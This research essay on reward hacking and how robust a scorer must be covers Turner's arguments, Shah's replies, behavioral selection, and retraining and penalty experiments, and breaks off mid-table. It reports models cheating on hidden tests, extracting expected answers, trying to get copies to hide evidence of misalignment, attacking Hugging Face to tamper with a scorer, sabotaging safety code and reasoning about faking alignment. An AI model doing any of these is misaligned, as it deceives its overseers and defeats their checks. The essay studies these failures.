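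The example assumes that training strengthens a general habit of inspection rather than a separate trick for each task. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a reason to expect this. Narrow tricks don't help a model in an unfamiliar training environment, so if a broader motive leads it to do what scores well there, training strengthens that motive. They compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. The pressure toward a broader motive is weaker if developers use only a handful of scoring methods, since the model could then do well with one trick for each.

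### Turner's case that reward is not the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that training will probably not produce agents that care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Turner argues that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza with friends is mostly thinking about the friends, the shop and the slice in front of them. When the first bite triggers a reward in the brain, those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward become more likely only if the person was having them and they helped lead to the bite. Similarly, if a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, the robot's rewarded thoughts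 are about trash. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. He sees a reason for it not to, because rewarding itself for pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. He also points out that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally.

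This reply shows that a score does not determine a motive. But its example has a perfect scorer and works only while reward and goal coincide. Once a model samples exploits and is rewarded for them without reaching the goal, selection favors motives that track the score over motives that track the goal. Many different motives could still track the score equally well.

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay was about policy-gradient methods without a planning model. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum request for proofs or experiments on the question, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

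A bigger problem for the argument is that reinforcement learning now usually starts from a language model, a case Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analyzed. He expected agents to form other values before they had any concept of reward, so early training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since withdrawn his argument about timing for this reason. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

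### Cheating by recent models

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed much of the difference to o3 being able to see the whole scoring function in the first set, which makes scoring errors easier to find.

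A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The first case is close to the definition of deliberate search, because the model used some of its submissions to learn about the scorer.

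The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

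In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

None of this directly refutes Turner. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a test from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and he regards nearly all the cheating seen so far as the first kind. A model that extracts the expected answer may have learned a loose standard for completing the task, and it might not be pursuing the reward at all.

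For a developer who relies on the tests, though, the distinction matters less than Turner suggests. Suppose a model wants its tests to pass and doesn't care about reward. If it plans around what the tests will accept, it is a grader-optimizer with the tests as its grader, and it has the same reason to look for their errors as a model that wants reward. So even if Turner's claim about reward is true, the robustness problem can still arise in the tests used to compute the reward.

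These motives are also hard to tell apart by watching a model work. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended aim behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Apollo therefore fine-tunes the model on synthetic documents that change what it believes the grader rewards, so that the two aims conflict. If the model's behavior follows the new belief, it is at least partly pursuing the grader's approval. One reader of the forum version wondered whether the test works partly because no developer yet uses such a test in training. If a developer did, the test would become another scorer, and models could learn to do well on it for the wrong reasons.

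METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. METR thought a later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

### How far learned cheating spreads

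These tests show what finished models do but not which part of training caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to train models on flawed scores themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding environments that a model could exploit. Both models learned to do so reliably, and both also exploited other environments with a different structure. After this training, both sought reward more often than before, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence that training can strengthen something broader than the exploits it rewards. However, the environments were built to be hackable, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

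Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, examined whether learning to exploit scoring errors affects a model's other behavior. The researchers first gave a model information about reward hacks, either in a prompt or through additional training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were known to be exploitable. The model learned the hacks and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. When it was asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Further training on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of the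 misalignment remained in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions on its own.

The researchers supplied the first step of the process by telling the model about the hacks in advance, so the study is better evidence about what happens once a model is hacking than about how soon a model would start. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the results with open models and tools. Misalignment appeared again, and there was more of it in training runs where the model reasoned openly about the hack. When these researchers added a penalty during training, some models still learned to hack but claimed in their reasoning to be solving the problem properly.

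Yudelson and Ivanov did not find egregious misalignment, although their models hacked readily. The spread of cheating to new tasks therefore looks better supported than the spread from cheating to sabotage. The argument about scorers depends only on the spread to new tasks, since a model can be harmless in conversation and still search every test suite for mistakes.

### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's researchers prevented much of the wider misalignment without fixing the score. They added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack and did so in more than 99 percent of attempts, but misalignment at the end of training was 75 to 90 percent lower.

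The policy-gradient formula shows why a change of prompt can matter when the actions and scores are the same. For a language model, the update for an answer a to a prompt x is proportional to

r(a) ∇log π_θ(a | x)

The prompt appears in the gradient, so rewarding the same hack under a different prompt changes the weights differently.

Take a model with only two weights, w and v, and let the log-odds of hacking be

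w + vz

where z is 1 if the prompt permits hacking and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model starts with a 1 percent chance of hacking under an ordinary prompt, which is a log-odds of about −4.6. Training under that prompt can only change w. By the time the model hacks 99 percent of the time, w has risen by 9.2, and the model hacks 99 percent of the time wherever the prompt is ordinary.

Suppose permission adds 4.6 to the log-odds, so that with the inoculation prompt the model hacks half the time from the start. Training then needs to add only 4.6 more to reach 99 percent. Both weights have the same gradient, so each contributes half of the increase. When the developer removes the permission, the log-odds are −4.6 + 2.3 = −2.3, and the model hacks about 9 percent of the time. The two runs therefore behave very differently after training, even though they finish it with the same hacking rate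 and score.

A large network need not divide the change so neatly, and this example covers only hacking, not the wider misalignment that Anthropic measured. That misalignment may arise because a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disregard instructions, or to act like the kind of character that would. When the instructions permit cheating, cheating is consistent with following them. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this in terms of selection. Inoculation brings the instructions closer to what the scorer rewards, so a motive to follow instructions is more likely to survive training.

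They also describe a subtler possibility. A well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer might keep its good intentions but come to believe, falsely, that developers want hard-coded answers. It would write the same programs as a model that had learned to cheat, but it would stop if developers convinced it that they didn't want hard-coded answers.

Inoculation prompting is good evidence for Turner's chisel view. If a model simply came to want whatever scored well, a sentence in the prompt wouldn't change what it wanted. Inoculation doesn't fix the scorer, though. The model exploits the tests almost every time, so developers still don't get working programs for the tasks with flawed tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with penalties for detected hacks, using Qwen3-4B in two settings. In one, the model could overwrite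 its tests, and in the other, a medical conversation, it earned part of its reward for flattery. The best of these interventions performed about as well as training in an environment with no way to hack.

### Correct answers reached by suspect reasoning

If the prompt can reduce the harm done by a flawed score, it might also undo the benefit of a correct one. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on small programming problems. Each problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

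The researchers first generated solutions with a prompt that told the model it had to pass the tests to be rewarded, even if that required special-casing. Even then, it hacked only 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, then used a language model to select ones that weren't hacks and filter out any hacks that remained. The final set had only 146 examples, so Azarbal could check many of them by hand and remove two or three hacks that the language model had missed. Finally, they trained the model to imitate these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

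On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The reasoning the model wrote before each solution probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent included an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified a test as wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake and considered adding a condition to work around it, then wrote the correct function. Although the final program was labeled correctly, training also reinforced the reasoning about working around the test.

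A second possibility is that the solutions carry a hidden statistical trace of the prompt that only a copy of the same model would pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the original prompt, so a hidden trace can't explain the whole effect. One reader suggested that the honest endings reduce hacking while the suspicious reasoning increases it, so the result depends on how much a model already hacks.

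The experiment used one type of task and trained the model by imitation of selected answers, not reinforcement learning. Several readers asked what would happen if the model were trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, since developers don't normally encourage hacks while generating data and then hide the encouragement.

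It does, however, offer an experimental parallel to Shah's quartz example, in which a correct reward strengthened the wrong idea. A scorer that never mistakes a hack for an honest program may still strengthen a model's tendency to hack if it looks only at the program. Scoring results robustly is therefore not enough to get the outcome developers want. Azarbal has also worked on the reverse procedure, recontextualization, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior and then reinforces them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. The aim is to make the model behave well even when its instructions would allow misbehavior.

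### Motives that the same selection can favor

Since the score doesn't determine the model's motive, it helps to ask which motives would do well under a given score. Mallen and Shlegeris call anything inside a model that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. In their behavioral selection model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to strengthen it. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, and identify several motives that could each earn the maximum reward.

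| Motive | What the model wants | Why training favors it | Likely response if developers openly offer high reward for harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High reward | Reward determines what training strengthens | Accepts |
| Influence-seeking | To keep its influence when developers deploy it | It does whatever preserves that influence | Declines, to avoid being found out |
| Scheming | Some later result, such as more paperclips | Influence in deployment is a means to that result | Probably declines, for the same reason |
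| A mixture of narrower motives | Different things in different settings, such as passing tests or pleasing a rater | Together they cover everything the score rewards | Depends on the mixture |

Mallen and Shlegeris group the first two as fitness-seekers because both aim at being selected or at something that directly causes selection. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the usual case for reward-seeking applies to the whole group. Reward is a simple goal that a model can pursue without unnecessary reasoning about distant ends, and so are several similar goals.

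The motive developers intend is missing from the table because a flawed scorer puts it at a disadvantage. A model that passes only the correct tests scores lower than one that also passes the wrong ones. The intended motive may survive anyway, because training doesn't push behavior all the way to the optimum. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the outcome to depend on both selection and what they call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes some motives more likely than others. A single general aim may be more likely than many separate ones because it is simpler, and habits may be more likely than a schemer's longer chain of reasoning because they are quicker. Habits from pretraining also matter, and they think many current models finish training without some of the hacks that selection would favor because the models never tried those hacks.

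How robust a scorer has to be depends on which of these motives emerges. A reward-seeker has reason to look for errors in any scorer. A schemer has reason to exploit errors in training only when that helps it reach deployment, and it may pass up an exploit that would reveal its motives. A model with a mixture of narrow motives might have learned a few tricks but have no general interest in the scorer, and correcting the errors behind those tricks could then be enough. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that motives that produce nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

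According to the same post, the most important thing its model leaves out is reflection, since a capable AI might change its motives by thinking about them. The order of events in training may also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that tries a hack early on, is caught and penalized a few times, and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. If training often works like this, the scores given to early hacks could determine whether the AI ever starts looking for the scorer's later mistakes.

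## Whether the scorer is fixed, and where it has to be right

Developers correct a scorer's mistakes between runs by retraining reward models, repairing broken tests and changing training environments, and some now revise the scorer during a run. The third premise of the reply to Turner is that designers fix the score in advance and that it is wrong somewhere training reaches. If developers make repairs fast enough, either part of that premise may not stay true for long.

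### Retraining between rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining the proxy helps. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion weights. In each of four rounds, the latest language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller proxy on these choices and optimized a language model with 410 million weights against it.

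In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the language model was about 200 units of KL divergence from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at such distances if the researchers restarted the language model from its original version each round. Training each proxy on the preferences from every round so far worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

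Without the restarts, when each round continued from the previous round's model, the model over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds, even though the proxy had new data. Correcting a scorer therefore doesn't necessarily undo the effects of its earlier errors. The set-up also favors retraining, because the gold model's choices are right by definition, whereas human raters can repeat the same mistake in every round.

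### Repair during a run

*Cooper* (2025) compares training a model on mathematics problems with a fixed reward model and with one that researchers kept updating. With the fixed one, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated one, accuracy finished at 58.05 percent. But a fixed reward based on rules also produced steady improvement, so a fixed scorer is harmful only if it incorrectly scores what the model learns to produce. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a system that writes its own practice problems. There too, reward hacking appeared when the researchers left the grading model untrained, and early hacking fell substantially when they trained it along with the rest of the system.

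Another method keeps the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using a model that writes replies to counseling patients. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies, looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote at most one new penalty. A second language model checked every reply against the current penalties.

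Without penalties, an external measure of quality peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training, and about 60 percent of replies came to begin with "Okay". With penalties, quality ended at 3.84. The model that wrote the penalties also judged quality, but a different judge ranked the two runs the same way. The "Okay" habit spread in the run with penalties too, until a penalty specifically covered it, because the method can only respond to habits that have already appeared.

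Baldo and colleagues then used the habits they had discovered to train a better reward model, adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.48 and 78.61 percent. Training against the new reward model eventually lowered quality too, mostly through habits that the penalty writer had not found before, so fixing the known errors had not made the scorer robust to new ones.

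In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent revised the whole scoring procedure every five steps. A revision took effect only if it did better than the current scorer on the same recent answers. In writing tasks, 6.5 percent of the final model's answers showed known patterns of reward hacking, compared with 13.8 percent under a fixed rubric and 7.7 percent before training.

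The same researchers also used the finished scorer from the start of a new run. The resulting model scored 60.6 for quality on role-play, compared with 65.7 when the scorer had changed during training and 60.9 for the untrained model. Perhaps the finished scorer suited the answers a model gives late in training but was a poor guide to its early ones. If so, developers can't get the same benefit by applying all the repairs at the start.

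Whether repairs to the scorer keep pace with an exploit depends on how fast the exploit spreads and how soon reviewers notice it. Suppose an exploit starts in one output in 1,000, and reviewers read 32 outputs every five steps. If the odds of the exploit grow by 10 percent each step, the reviewers have about a 90 percent chance of seeing it before it reaches 3 percent of outputs. If the odds double each step, they have a 37 percent chance of missing it at the first review, and by the second review it accounts for half of all outputs.

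Reviewers must also be able to recognize the exploit. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that systems relying only on self-generated rewards often fail to develop a reliable evaluator, and that they still need human preference data. If a scorer and a model learn only from each other, they may develop the same blind spot, which no review schedule will expose.

### The objection about static graders

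One reader of Turner's essays thought his argument worked only against simple graders that nobody updates, that ignore warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and that have to handle an enormous range of plans. The reader suggested that a grader comparing each plan with a billion graded patterns would probably work just as well without a few of those patterns.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* considers the related proposal that the grader should get smarter along with the agent. Turner answers that the grader would then have to correctly judge every plan the agent was smart enough to consider, at every stage of the agent's development. He sees no realistic way to guarantee that. None of the updated scorers in the experiments was free of errors, which supports his view. But the updates still produced better models, and a developer needs nothing more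 from a scorer used only in training.

Turner also thinks the important question is which scores have to be right for a series of updates to turn out well, not whether the reward function stays the same. The network receives only changes to its weights, so someone could overwrite the scorer's code after each update and restore it before the next without changing the result. On this view, a changing scorer is one more way of producing a series of updates.

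### Three standards of correctness

Someone who demands a correct scorer might want it to be right about the situations that come up in training, those the model could bring about, or every possible input. These standards are very different in Turner's maze, where an experimenter watches through one-way glass.

| The scorer must be right about | Example in the maze | Arguments that need it |
|---|---|---|
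| Situations that training samples | The runs the experimenter watches | The weak version of the reply to Turner, and Turner's own account of training |
| Situations the model can bring about | A false display, if the AI has the means to build one | Christiano's plan and Shah's defense of imperfect graders |
| Every possible input | Any image that could appear behind the glass | The strong version of the reply, and plans for an agent that searches every possible plan |

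Even the most modest standard is harder to meet than it looks, because training changes the answers the model produces. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that a reward model can predict preferences well on the answers it learned from, yet fail on those from an optimized model. This would explain why Baldo and colleagues saw no sign of the new habits in test accuracy.

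Shah thought that a grader could have errors even when an agent was trying to maximize its output, as long as it was robust enough that the agent couldn't exploit them. Christiano similarly required that the agent be unable to predict where the score departs from human judgement. Both requirements get stricter as the agent becomes more capable. For example, an experimenter might be fooled by a false display, but this doesn't matter until somebody gives the AI the tools to build one.

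The requirement is also stricter for a grader that judges plans than for one that judges results. The AI in the maze would have to build a display to affect the experimenter, but an agent can submit a plan to its own grader just by thinking of it, so the grader has to be right about every plan the agent can imagine.

Turner reports that another researcher, Daniel Ziegler, looks for two guarantees. The first is that people can grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand, and the second is that the AI makes at least an adequate decision in every possible situation after deployment. Turner thinks both ask for too much. He doubts that any human has ever behaved adequately in every possible situation, and he expects a well-meaning AI to avoid situations that would make it behave badly. That is a reasonable hope for an AI that already has good values and can foresee such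 situations, but it doesn't help designers who don't yet know whether they have built such an AI.

### The gold-coin dialogue

The maze comes from Turner's imagined dialogue with Hubinger, in which training has produced an AI that reliably goes to the gold coin in every realistic situation where it believes one is nearby. This AI has no use for a false display. It also doesn't matter that its training rewards would have suited an AI that wanted to touch any metal disk.

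The two disagree about how easily designers could get such an AI. Hubinger, as Turner portrays him, wants extra reward data to guard against silver coins and deception. He mentions an earlier incident in which a robot trained on human feedback fooled its raters into thinking it was holding an object by placing its hand between the object and the camera. Turner said he would probably disagree about that incident too, but didn't discuss it further.

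If every training maze contains only gold coins, an AI that wants metal disks gets as much reward as one that wants gold, however many mazes it solves. Mazes with both gold and silver coins would distinguish the two AIs, as long as the experimenter could tell gold from silver. To discourage deception, trainers need runs in which the AI attempts it and the experimenter notices. Adding either kind of data increases the number of situations the scorer has to judge correctly, but doesn't require it to be right about every possible input.

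Turner also warns that searching for difficult cases can backfire. Suppose trainers generate scenarios meant to tempt a well-meaning AI into leaving its laboratory without permission. One scenario convinces it that somebody outside is dying and there is no time to ask, so it goes to help. The scorer correctly penalizes it for leaving, but the update also makes the AI less inclined to help people in danger. Turner calls this concern mostly theoretical, and he does not conclude that trainers should avoid adversarial training altogether.

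### Errors that come up without a search

Some scoring errors come up in ordinary use, while others appear only if something searches for them. A test suite that misjudges any program run on 29 February will do so within a few years. A suite that passes any program containing one particular string of 40 random characters may never be given a program that contains it. Gradient descent is likely to reinforce the first error if training runs long enough, but the second matters only if the model can infer the string.

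In a related forum discussion, one participant worried about strange inputs that would break a trained model, like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. Another answered that if the inputs change, developers can retrain on the new ones and repeat until the model stabilizes. The second participant thought tasks where even a few errors are too many were the harder problem.

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* uses that distinction to define low-stakes situations, in which people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and only its average behavior over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the mistakes add up to lasting harm.

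Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the result of any one of them, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the AI's total loss, compared with a fully aligned one, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1, the limit after a million decisions is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is so large that the limit is meaningless.

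Christiano values each decision on the assumption that all later ones will be aligned, so the AI's total loss is the sum of its losses on each decision. If the aligned model it is compared with stays fixed, gradient descent provably bounds this sum when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

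The argument also assumes that trainers can score each decision correctly. If raters approve a wrong decision, more training reinforces it instead of correcting it. When stakes are low, designers don't have to anticipate every difficult case, but their scorer still has to be right about the cases that arise.

Christiano doesn't think low stakes guarantee safety. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, he thinks AI could cause enormous trouble if people couldn't understand what each step was doing. In the experiments with retrained reward models, exploits kept appearing in runs where no single answer could do much damage. This makes one later reader's view of his post, that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, look premature.

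The condition also fails if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. For example, retraining the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could not undo the attack.

### Early and late training

Turner thinks good scores matter most early and midway through training, because once an AI was far more capable than the people training it, their scores would make no difference. Such an AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, or set the loss itself if it did. Turner says this suggests, but doesn't prove, that designers should concentrate on the period when the AI's values are still forming, which is also when people can supervise it more easily.

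David Udell offered Turner a comparison with raising children. Parents don't try to design a childhood in which even a genius determined to excel at everything would turn out well. They sometimes encourage behavior in a child that they wouldn't want an adult to pursue with full intelligence. The comparison helps Turner only if AI systems develop similarly, with early rewards shaping values that later resist bad incentives.

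The failed recoveries in Wolf and colleagues' experiment partly support Turner, since they show that early errors can have lasting effects. But on his argument, scoring stops mattering only once an AI controls its own updates. Before then, there may be a long period when a model can exploit its scorer but can't stop training from changing the model. The models that METR caught cheating on tests seem to be in that period. In the counseling experiment, quality rose before it fell, so a good start did not protect the model from the reward model's later errors. Designers therefore can't neglect late scores, even if scores would stop mattering for a superintelligence.

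### Tampering with the scorer

Every score comes from a physical process, such as a program running on a server or a person pressing a button. Turner argues that no such process is safe for a sufficiently capable agent to maximize. Even if the process produces huge numbers whenever the AI does what people want, anyone able to alter it could make the numbers larger still. An agent that has this ability and searches for the highest possible output will therefore tamper with the process, or do something else that scores even higher and has nothing to do with what people want.

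Turner adds that penalties for tampering don't solve this problem. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step. An agent that tampers loses 100 points per step for ten steps, then controls the scorer and awards itself 10 points per step. From the 123rd step onwards, the tampering agent has the higher total. But the argument requires a patient agent. If each step counts for 10 percent less than the one before, tampering never gives the higher total.

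A cap on the score weakens the argument too, because tampering can't improve on full marks. But tampering can still make full marks more likely. An agent that expects honest work to earn full marks 99 percent of the time has a small reason to tamper if it is sure that tampering would work.

The argument shows that no scorer can meet the strictest standard if an agent can alter it and gain by doing so. This is a reason not to build grader-optimizers, as Turner intends it to be, but it doesn't show that training will lead to tampering. A policy gradient can directly reinforce tampering only after the model has tried it, and developers can make that less likely by running the scorer on a machine the model can't access. So whether a scorer is good enough for the situations a model can bring about depends on computer security as well as accurate judgement.

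## What changes when the inner–outer division is dropped

Turner expected many reasons for pessimism about alignment to disappear, and not to return under other names, once researchers stopped dividing the problem into outer and inner parts. The fifth premise of the reply to him implies that at least one does return, because a flawed score can damage a model in training however people divide the problem. Shah defended a broader version of this view in a forum discussion.

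### How an agent thinks and how training shapes it

Another participant in that discussion, who mostly defended Turner, distinguished how a finished agent should make decisions from how to train it to decide that way. Turner's case against grader-optimizers concerns the agent's decisions, while the reply based on gradient descent concerns its training. The participant thought designers should probably avoid grader-optimizers but would probably still need a grader to train the agents they did want.

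So neither argument refutes the other. A developer can choose rewards very carefully and still hope for a model that does not pursue them. But anyone choosing between the two designs has to consider both questions, as Shah insisted.

Turner objects that a system with a grader-optimizer works against itself, because the agent looks for ways to trick the grader while the designers try to make the grader harder to trick. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he borrows a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Shah replies that people and a values-executor also work against each other if its values are slightly wrong, because the people try to correct its values while the agent pursues plans that suit the values it has.

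Turner's defender replied that such an agent wants to keep its current values and doesn't want to move them further from human ones. Shah pointed out that a grader-optimizer likewise wants to keep its current grader and doesn't want to make it less accurate. He cared about what each agent would do to the world, and expected both to do harm if their aims were wrong.

### Matching failures

Shah turned this into a challenge. He asked for a story in which a grader-optimizer causes a bad outcome and for which he couldn't supply a similar story about a values-executor. These pairs follow his pattern:

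| Failure of a grader-optimizer | Counterpart for a values-executor |
|---|---|
| A boy who wants his mother to judge him hard-working learns to look busy | A boy who was meant to value hard work values difficulty, and gets worse and worse grades in harder and harder courses |
| An AI persuades its grader that a useless plan will produce diamonds | Trainers mistook pictures for diamonds, so the AI produces pictures |
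| An AI that wants to believe it has diamonds tampers with its own senses | Trainers rewarded an AI when it saw diamonds, so it tampers with its senses to see more of them |

As in Shah's quartz example, the boy's mother need not make any mistakes. Suppose that for years his hardest homework also teaches him the most, and she praises him for doing it. Her praise is then consistent with both a love of difficulty and a love of learning. The two lead to different choices only when he can choose his own courses. To prevent a love of difficulty, she would have needed to praise him earlier for choosing an easier task that taught him more.

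The paired stories end similarly but begin differently. In each values-executor story, training has failed to produce the intended value. A grader-optimizer can fail even when training has given it exactly the aim its designers chose, which is to get a high verdict from a particular grader. Shah objected that if everything had gone according to plan, the grader would be perfect and the agent couldn't manipulate it. His opponent had assumed a plan that covered the agent's aim but not the grader's quality.

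Shah also doubted that only grader-optimizers search for errors. An AI that values diamonds and runs fleets of factories might find a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale, even a saving of 0.001 percent would be worth having, so the AI would have to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings would keep leading it to doubtful cases like this.

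Turner's defender expected the AI to handle those cases carefully. If the AI relaxed its standard today, it might end up filling the universe with stones that it doesn't now consider diamonds. It might therefore refuse the new process until it found a way to avoid relaxing the standard again.

Shah thought a grader-optimizer could be just as careful. Someone who wanted to feel that they owned many diamonds might study neuroscience before putting electrodes in their brain, to make sure that the person who had the feeling afterwards would still be them. So both agents can protect their own aims, but this helps the designers only if the agent has the aims they intended.

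### One difficulty or two

Turner's defender thought grader-optimizers added a second design task. Designers of a values-executor have to make its decisions depend on diamonds, while designers of a grader-optimizer have to make its decisions depend on the grader's verdict and then ensure that no plan the agent can imagine would earn a high verdict without producing diamonds. An AI probably learns the idea of a diamond about as easily as the idea of a grader, so using a grader doesn't make the first task enough easier to make up for the second.

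Another reader wrote the difficulty of building a values-executor as d₁, the difficulty of instilling the intended aim, and that of building a grader-optimizer as d₁ + d₂, where d₂ is the difficulty of making the grader robust. Shah estimated that d₂ would be close to zero once designers had dealt with d₁, because both depend on accurately evaluating the AI's plans. Trainers need accurate evaluation to instill the right values, since otherwise they will sometimes reward plans based on the wrong ones, and accurate evaluation already gives them a robust grader.

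Shah called this argument very loose. He allowed that an 80 percent solution to the evaluation problem might be enough to train a values-executor, while a grader-optimizer might need one that was more than 99 percent complete.

This exception could greatly change the comparison. Suppose designers have a 40 percent chance of learning to evaluate plans well enough to instill good values. If the same ability is enough to make a grader robust, both designs have a 40 percent chance of success. But if a robust grader requires a higher standard of evaluation, which designers have only a 10 percent chance of reaching, a grader-optimizer is a quarter as likely to succeed.

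The exception is plausible because trainers only have to judge the plans a model produces while it learns, whereas a grader-optimizer goes on to choose plans that its grader will rate highly. The reward model in the counseling experiment likewise helped at first but did harm under heavier optimization.

Judging results accurately may also fail to instill good values. The boy's mother praised the right homework, and the coding model trained on correctly labeled programs still hacked more often. Turner's defender therefore thought the deeper problem was understanding the reasons behind a model's decisions. Trainers who could read those reasons could strengthen the good ones even when a plan was too complicated to check.

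Shah accepted this as accurate evaluation. He required only that the evaluations be correct, whether or not they rested on a prediction of the plan's consequences. By this point he and Turner's defender largely agreed, and the defender said it wasn't obvious that values-executors were the more promising design.

Turner's defender preferred values-executors because a grader-optimizer would need an outside restraint for as long as it ran and would not aim to keep that restraint working. Shah would have chosen grader-optimizers if forced, because people don't yet know what they want an AI to value. A grader can represent uncertainty about whether diamonds or sapphires are better and rate plans higher if they help people find out. Trainers of a values-executor must decide which to reward, though they don't have to define it precisely. For example, raters can teach an AI to do a backflip without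 defining one.

Turner summarized the disagreement for Shah by guessing how hard each of them considered each step:

| Step | Design | Turner | Shah |
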